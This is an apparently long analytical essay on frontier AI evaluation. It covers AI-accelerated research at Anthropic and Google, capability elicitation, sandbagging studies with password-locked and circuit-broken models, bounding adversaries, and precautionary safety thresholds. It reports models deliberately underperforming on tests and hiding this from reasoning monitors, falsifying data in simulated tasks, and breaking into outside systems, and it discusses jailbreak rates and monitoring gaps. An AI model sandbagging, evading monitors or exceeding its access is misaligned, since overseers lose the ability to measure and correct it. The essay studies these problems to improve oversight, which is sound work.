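Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to also give them more chips for experiments, since new ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. Counting this growth in computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

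Tadepalli's model is close to Cotra's, but gives labour slightly more weight:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If labour and computing power both triple, progress in methods triples too. If only labour had tripled, progress would have been 1.8 times as fast, so AI by itself would explain about 40% of the increase, and the rest would require more chips.

Tadepalli's calculation does not measure AI's total effect. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the chips are partly a result of AI, and the whole increase might not have happened without it. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, less of the increase is due to AI. The distinction also matters for policy, because a limit on research computing could slow progress even if the models kept improving as assistants.

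The same observed acceleration is compatible with very different amounts of help from AI, depending on how much computing power is available for experiments. In Cotra's model, making methods advance 2.5 times as fast takes a labour speed-up of about 6.3 times if computing power is unchanged, but only 2.1 times if experiments have three times as many chips as they otherwise would.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which Cotra notes is close to the tenfold estimate. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence, which seems right. People in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up, and people who switch to work that AI does well can report a large speed-up without getting nearly that much more research done.

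### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Cotra, the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

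Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could also use an account of exactly how AI speeds up research. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

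The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw all of it might therefore reach a different conclusion, but outsiders currently can't see it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check this finding.

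### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. But in an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

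These statements can both be true, because AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. Suppose a lab used to gain ten points a year on some index, but would have gained only seven this year without AI because the easy ideas had run out. If AI adds three points, it accounts for 30% of the year's progress, but the pace hasn't changed. Google's safety report compares the present with the past, whereas the chief was describing what contributed to the gains.

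They may also have been talking about different things. Kavukcuoglu credited AI with better models and a faster launch schedule. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. Releasing four versions in five weeks is fast, but they aren't four successive improvements in ability. More of the acceleration could also have come after Google finished its report, though a few weeks is a short time for the overall pace to change much.

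Neither statement estimates how fast Google would have progressed without AI. Google wrote the safety report to assess danger, while an interview with a financial newspaper is a chance to impress investors and customers. I would give the report more weight on the overall pace because Google examined that question directly in it, but no outside group seems to have checked the report with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

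Google's figures illustrate how little data on AI coding shows about research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but that Google found no significant overall acceleration. This may be partly because about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. But that figure doesn't rule out a speed-up, since a few minutes of guidance might replace a day of programming.

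Anthropic and Google could also have had different experiences, since they have different models, staff and computing power. Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 may make its later pace look more unusual. Without a shared measure and similar access to both companies, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is real.

### Seeing the effect too late

Outsiders can do much more in biology and cyber than in AI research. AISI can build its own network and let a model attack it, and Active Site could run its laboratory trial with commercial models. To measure the pace of AI research, an outsider needs the developer's training records, its unreleased models' scores and time with its staff. The developer can refuse any of these and decides how much of the result the public sees.

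Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much this can matter. Brinsa compares the public version, which described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling, with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

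Even with full access, measuring a trend takes time. If a company produces new models at regular intervals, halving the observation period almost triples the uncertainty about the trend, because there are fewer models and they cover a shorter time. The lower end of METR's interval, based on about a year of data, was 1.5. After six months, the same method probably would not have ruled out no change. By the time the trend was clear, Anthropic had already made about an extra year's worth of progress.

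Forecasts didn't settle the question. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates also rose within weeks as newer models arrived. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote.

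Some evidence is available sooner, but it is weaker. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that the survey covered 16 people. If they had been a random sample and all had answered no to a question, up to 17% of all staff might still have answered yes. METR's original review, published in May (2026), also criticised the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated R&D, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

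The same review found that the argument left out any speed-up before full automation. A company that waits until models can replace its scientists could miss the acceleration that makes such models arrive sooner. METR recommended reporting indicators that would change earlier and running larger, more detailed surveys. Anthropic's current threshold also covers expected acceleration. In early November, as Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected of future models.

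## How do evaluators know the model was tested at full strength?

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that OpenAI trained a copy of the model further, and the copy beat the company's baseline for human experts. The gain combined new ability with ability that the refusals had hidden.

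The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in tests and what someone could get it to do. Evaluators can narrow the gap but can't measure what remains, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that safeguards have to cover more than the abilities a model has shown in tests.

### Why scores come out too low

Refusals are the easiest cause of underperformance to notice and remove. OpenAI rewarded a copy of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and the copy could still answer difficult science questions. But a model that has stopped refusing may still perform below its ability. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, suggests that such a model could still be averse to dangerous tasks and do them badly. It might also imitate what a typical person would write when it could do better.

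Weak prompts are harder to rule out, because there is always another prompt to try. A common technique is to show the model a few worked examples before the real question. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that had been told to answer badly. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on general-knowledge questions from about 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%. Because the same technique can help one model and hurt another, evaluators try several prompts and keep the best.

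Keeping the best score can also exaggerate what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly with each of 20 prompts. If evaluators test each prompt on a different set of 100 questions, the highest score will be about 59% on average, purely by luck. They can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to measure the score.

A model may also lack a tool that an attacker would give it. Web browsing improved gpt-oss's biology results, so OpenAI trained the model to use a browser well. Browsing helped little with hacking. The model didn't open the browser in 74% of its attempts, and what it found there helped in only 4%. But OpenAI gave it only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues note that software that divides a task among several agents has improved results in other studies. Such differences in tools may help explain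 why Irregular and OpenAI got such different cyber results from GPT-6 Astra.

Larger computing budgets help with some tasks but not others. OpenAI had gpt-oss answer the same biology questions many times and took its most common answer to each, but the scores didn't rise. This method removes occasional mistakes, but it can't help when the most common answer is wrong. Extra attempts help more in hacking, where an attacker can check each result. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

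Further training can add skill as well as remove refusals. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but its scores on harder puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and the hacking practice didn't fix these. Better training might still have achieved more. OpenAI had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train the model on, and it didn't put back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

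People also find better prompts, tools and training methods after a model's release, so evaluators have to repeat their tests with the new methods.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Evaluators can check their methods on a model with an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden, because the researchers know what the model can really do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) describes a "password-locked" model, which shows the ability only when its prompt contains a password. The researchers measure the ability with the password, then see how much of it evaluators can recover without the password. This is a form of the positive control that Kaur recommends.

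*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind, trained with a method called circuit breaking that disrupts the model's internal representation of the hidden skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds. On a coding task, only further training recovered it from the tougher kind. The results may differ because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a working program needs many correct lines in a row.

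In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues tested more methods on the multiple-choice models from that study. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Five worked examples | Evaluator writes the start of the answer | Further training of the whole model | Training selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 28.2 | 52.3 |
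| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4 | 50.3 | 17.8 | 51.6 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Further training did much worse than prompting on both password-locked models, and worked examples did badly on both circuit-broken models. An evaluator who relied on only one of the first three methods would have badly underestimated one model if that method was writing the start of the answer, and at least two if it was either of the others.

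The last column shows the researchers' own method. It identifies attention heads, the components that carry information between words, whose activity becomes less coordinated when a model underperforms, and trains adjustments to those heads alone. It was also the most consistent method. Training all of the first model produced results that varied by about 17 percentage points across five runs, so a single disappointing run is weak evidence of what training could recover.

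### A contest between two teams

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. One team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to hide abilities, as a stand-in for sandbagging. The other team had to work out which two.

At first, the investigators could question the models and examine their internal activity but not train them. After 160 hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

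Training worked much better for restoring the models' hidden abilities than for identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of a task, repeated many times, restored each model's full performance on that task. The investigators still missed one of the sandbagging models, because it underperformed only on hacking tasks, which use tools, and they ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. Training it on other tasks didn't help.

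Honest models sometimes improved after training too, by ten percentage points in one case, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do can train every model on correct examples and use the higher of its scores before and after training, whether or not it had been holding back.

A model's score after training may include things it has just learned. In a noughts-and-crosses test, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in its one example. For the model that the investigators missed, training raised the hacking score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The larger figure may be the right estimate of what an attacker could achieve by training the model, but it is far too high as an estimate of what the model had been hiding.

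Taylor and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests, but this didn't restore the hidden abilities, and scores on most tasks fell. Developers often run their most sensitive tests on helpful-only models, which can still underperform even though they never refuse.

### When there are no correct examples

For many dangerous tasks, evaluators can't write a correct example to train the model on, either because nobody knows the answer or because writing it out would be dangerous. They can use reinforcement learning instead, but it rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

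In one common method, the model tries each problem several times and is trained to do more of what the better attempts did. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model makes eight independent attempts with a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%, so it will often have something to learn from. If the success rate is 0.1%, that chance falls below 1%.

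In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform and then tried to recover their abilities with reinforcement learning. One model normally passed about 65% of the tests on a set of coding tasks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that it came from a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of an early version that had been only weakly trained to underperform, but had little effect on a version with more of that training. The researchers then trained both versions on good answers written by a smaller model, and both recovered their full ability within about 100 training steps.

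A model that makes no progress during reinforcement learning may be unable to do the task, or it may never seriously attempt it. Evaluators can use even a few correct examples to tell the difference. It is encouraging that the successful examples here came from a less capable model, but the researchers could check that they were correct, which evaluators can't always do for open-ended research.

### Are planted abilities easier to find?

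Researchers who plant an ability in a model know that it exists and have a task that reveals it, whereas real evaluators have to guess what a model might be able to do. The planted ability may also be unusually easy to recover. Redwood Research argues that a little training could be enough to stop a model sandbagging, because the model already has the skill and only has to drop a simple rule about when not to use it. A model that underperforms for some other reason may have no such rule to drop.

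Some abilities may be hard for people to demonstrate. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to copy the humans could make it worse at those tasks. Researchers also can't plant an ability that nobody has brought out of a model, so these experiments test recovery only up to a level of ability that someone has already seen.

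In other respects, natural underperformance could be easier to find than the contest's. The team in the contest built its models to defeat the investigators, whereas an ordinary bad prompt isn't designed to resist improvement. The models had also learned to underperform by habit, without reasoning about it first. A model that had to work out when to underperform might write down its reasoning, where evaluators could read it.

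Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging could resist training more than password-locking does. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that a method is weak when it fails than that it will work on real sandbagging when it succeeds. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers hid themselves, a developer shouldn't use it to rule out an ability in a new model.

### Testing with a stronger attacker

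Evaluators testing for misuse only have to find what an attacker would find. Redwood Research therefore proposes running the test with "bounding adversaries", testers who are at least as dangerous as the real attackers. If the testers can't cause the harm with the model, the real attackers probably can't either.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, is available only through OpenAI's services. If the likely attackers are individuals working alone, OpenAI could hire 100 skilled people to work full time on getting dangerous help from the model. These testers would have more time and expertise than the attackers, and OpenAI could give them a helpful-only version that the attackers couldn't get. If the likely attackers are a wealthy criminal group, the testers would also need the computing power and specialist tools such a group could buy.

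This comparison holds only while conditions stay the same, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test as methods improved. For example, the point of danger might be a score of 60, with the testers' best score today at 40 and new methods adding at most four points every three months. OpenAI could then test every three months and strengthen its safeguards as soon as the score reached 56, because the score couldn't pass 60 before the next test.

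OpenAI couldn't do this with gpt-oss. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall the copies, even if a later test reveals a problem. At the same rate of improvement, new methods would add up to 48 points in three years. To keep the score from passing 60 in that time, OpenAI could release the model only if its best score was 12 or lower. It would also have to predict the rate of improvement correctly, instead of measuring it along the way.

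OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a strong hypothetical attacker. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that such tests should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious party could feasibly make to a model. The company assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further with its own best methods and concluded that the model still didn't reach the company's High capability level in biology or cyber.

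This was a much better test than checking how often the released model refused. Very few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But the test also had to account for every future user, including those who would have better methods. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find an adversary at least as capable as "the entirety of the ML research community".

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee a good bound either. Thieves could take the weights, and some companies let customers train private models through an online service. Wei warns in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that letting customers do this, or query a model repeatedly, gives an adversary more ways to improve it. Testers would need the same access. But the developer can close the service if a test goes badly, so the bound is easier to maintain than it would be if the weights were public.

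### An attacker nobody faces

If evaluators keep adding money, experts and computing power, they may end up measuring what criminals with OpenAI's resources could do. They would learn little about what ordinary criminals could do, and a developer that acted on the result might withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

This is a particular problem for thresholds about novices. A score that specialists achieve after weeks of training a model is a poor estimate of what novices would get from it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of the training data they built for gpt-oss probably required more expertise than a novice would have, and the novices in Active Site's trial often used the models poorly.

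But novices can use work that more skilled people have published. One skilled person can remove a downloadable model's refusals or improve its abilities and then publish the result, and people have already published many "uncensored" models. The skill of the best person willing to share their work may therefore matter more than the average user's. Outsiders' improvements to a model that stays on a company's servers spread less easily, although people can still share prompts and supporting software.

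Developers could make the results easier to interpret by reporting three scores for each test: one for the model as released, one with refusals removed and ordinary tools added, and one after expert training with a large budget. They would also need to describe who could realistically match the effort behind each score. This would keep readers from treating a high score that only a government could achieve as evidence about a lone amateur, or a low score from a quick test as a limit on what a government could do.

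### What if the model holds back?

Bounding adversaries stand in for people. They offer less protection if the model itself performs worse in tests than it would elsewhere.

OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to test whether it could. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

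These results show that Astra can underperform when asked to, but not that it chooses to. They still weaken one argument for trusting low scores. Redwood Research had listed a model's inability to think of ways to sandbag as evidence that it wasn't sandbagging, and developers can no longer rely much on that evidence for a model like Astra.

To learn whether models misbehave on their own, evaluators need tests in which nobody tells them to. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in such a test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. These tests measure sabotage and deception, so they are only indirect evidence about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on capability tests. Jang and colleagues found that leading models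 can reason about holding back during training if they have enough information about how the training works, but that they mostly lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one high setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo said that, because of this and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

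A model that knows it is being tested might try harder, as most students do in exams, rather than sandbag. Its score would then overstate how well it works for ordinary users. Counting how often a model mentions the test doesn't show whether awareness raised or lowered its score, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators can also look for strange patterns in the scores, such as a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones, or a new model that does worse than its predecessor. Redwood Research points out that a model that held back on only a few tasks might stand out, while if it held back on many, developers might train the behavior away as they tried to improve its performance. But scores also fall for ordinary reasons. Astra's drop on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, for example, is small enough to be chance.

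## What do developers conclude when a result is worrying but unclear?

Until 2025, AI companies usually released a model on the grounds that it couldn't give serious help with a biological weapon. Anthropic stopped making that argument for its best model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it provisionally applied stricter safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day without those safeguards.

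OpenAI made a similar change over several months. In the spring of 2025, it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June, it set out the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold. In July, ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary.

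Both companies adopted safeguards that might turn out to be unnecessary. They had no proof that their models were dangerous, but the models' scores had risen until it was hard to defend the claim that they lacked dangerous capabilities.

That can be the right choice even if a model is probably harmless. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, U the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and M the cost of missing ones. Adding safeguards is better when:

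p × M > (1 − p) × U, or p > U / (U + M)

Two companies could agree about the evidence and still make opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. If leaving out necessary safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, a developer should add them whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. A negative test result that lowers the probability from 30% to 8% wouldn't be reassuring enough. If leaving them out would be only three times as bad, the cut-off would be 25%, and the same result would justify doing without them.

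Outsiders also learn very little from "we cannot rule it out" about how likely the danger is. A company could truthfully say it whether the probability was 3% or 90%.

### What OpenAI knew about Astra

OpenAI based its 7 August 2026 statement about GPT-6 Astra on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had decided only the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cyber, and it published no scores. It paused the internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

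By 1 September, OpenAI had much better evidence, including Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. It now concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The two attacks were much stronger evidence than the score because they came close to the act the threshold describes.

The September conclusion still took some judgement. The condition in OpenAI's policy is that a model exploits many hardened systems "without human intervention". The announcement described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly weaker.

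If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, people inside the company could have kept using Astra for another 25 days without the August controls. Avoiding that delay is the main advantage of acting on "cannot rule out". Because OpenAI acted early, many of the controls were already in place when it designated Astra Critical, so the designation changed less inside the company than one might expect. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

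### Crossing a threshold by forecast

In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models hadn't met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Webull reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements. Three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but didn't claim to have observed the acceleration the threshold describes.

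*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering its shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

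These statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. The system card was about one existing model, while the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

Anthropic's declaration was a prediction, whereas OpenAI's August statement said that OpenAI didn't know what Astra could already do. A developer may be unable to rule out something it considers unlikely, but if it expects something, it presumably thinks it will probably happen. In that sense Anthropic made the stronger claim, even though it had observed less of what it was worried about.

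A forecast makes sense for this threshold because measurements of the pace of research arrive late. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't, as Zinner notes. If specialists with private data can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, waiting until they agree could mean acting months too late.

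Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecast about one can be checked later, but only if it includes a specific outcome and a date. According to Zinner, Anthropic's filing doesn't specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or a date, and METR couldn't discuss the company's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. Suppose Anthropic had published an 80% chance that its progress would be at least twice the baseline pace in the first half of 2027. If the pace turned out to be 1.4 times the baseline, outsiders would have some reason to trust its next forecast less.

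Even a published forecast could be hard to judge afterwards. If Anthropic slowed its research in response, the acceleration might never come, and nobody could be sure whether the forecast had been wrong. A prospectus also gives the company mixed incentives. Companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but many investors also want to hear about rapid progress.

The declaration's practical effect is unclear. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for closer logging and checks at this threshold, but doesn't require the company to pause.

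### What replaces an inability argument?

If a model can't carry out an attack, it doesn't matter who uses it or what it is inclined to do. Once a developer stops arguing that its model can't, it has to address both the users and the model's inclinations. OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to stop malicious people from using the model for serious attacks, and to detect and contain the model if it took harmful actions nobody had asked for.

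Refusals are usually the first safeguard a malicious user meets. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who got through once in 12 attempts wouldn't be delayed for long.

Developers therefore add more layers, such as classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content. If a classifier missed 10% of the 8.5% of jailbreaks that get past Astra's refusals, only 0.85% would get past both. This assumes that jailbreaks that get past the refusals are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. If they always got past both, the figure would still be 8.5%. To know which figure is closer to the truth, a developer has to attack the whole system, not just each layer separately.

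The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has a 0.85% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company notices and closes the account after five, the chance is about 4%. Catching repeated attempts can reduce the risk as much as a much better filter would, if the attacker can't open another account.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well it finds its own weaknesses. It runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching or beating the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September, and considered the goal achieved on 6 October.

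This is better evidence than a developer's general assurance that it has tested its filters. But finding more jailbreaks than the bounty hunters doesn't show how many are left. The overlap between the two searches would be more informative. Suppose the company finds 40 jailbreaks, outsiders find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The company has found two-thirds of the outsiders' jailbreaks, so it has perhaps found two-thirds of all of them. That would make about 60 in total, of which ten remain unknown. If only five were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 240, with 175 unknown. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. It works only if the two searches are independent and all the jailbreaks are about equally easy to find.)

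Anthropic hopes automated testing will eventually keep it ahead of government-backed attackers, but a comparison with bounty hunters can't show that it already does.

### How good is the monitoring?

In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR.

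Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it began the wider search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident. Searching old transcripts can establish what happened, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a safeguard has to work while the model is still acting.

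OpenAI monitors Astra as it works and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

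Together, these findings make the drop in flags hard to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If Astra then received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and most of its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. Still, a developer can't use the number of flags as evidence of good behaviour unless it also measures how much misbehaviour its monitor misses, for example by planting known cases among ordinary tasks.

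Developers who respond by limiting access to a model also need evidence that the limits work. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This helps only if the company can tell who its customers are and prevent theft of the model. The NCSC has reported that attackers use illegally resold access to commercial models, which suggests that identifying customers is already difficult.

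### A verdict that still depended on inability

Anthropic's risk reports also cover misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of models contributing to a catastrophe in this way to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low.

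Most of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models' intentions and the company's safeguards. The first of its eight main claims, and the only one directly about ability, is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

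METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

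The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. More access might have made them more or less worried.

Their verdict matters because the evidence they trusted most will probably weaken first. Models are becoming more capable, and if Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year will last about six months. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, listing among its limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their abilities could change suddenly with scale.

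In May, METR had accepted a similar conclusion about automated research, despite finding Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. One reason was that nobody had publicly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field since its release. This was reasonable evidence by May, but it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide in February whether to release the model.

### Which result would change a developer's mind?

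Critics of the 2025 evaluation reports complained that the companies published worrying scores and then declared their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI didn't explain why it still considered the model below High. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, but the only scores it published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. In cyber, OpenAI argued that its models didn't solve enough professional-level puzzles to be dangerous, but one of them had solved 70% and OpenAI didn't say how many would be enough.

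Some of the low scores also greatly understated what the models could do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better supporting software, other researchers got the same model to exploit 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer that used the original set-up and had promised to act at 50% would not have known that the model could pass that threshold.

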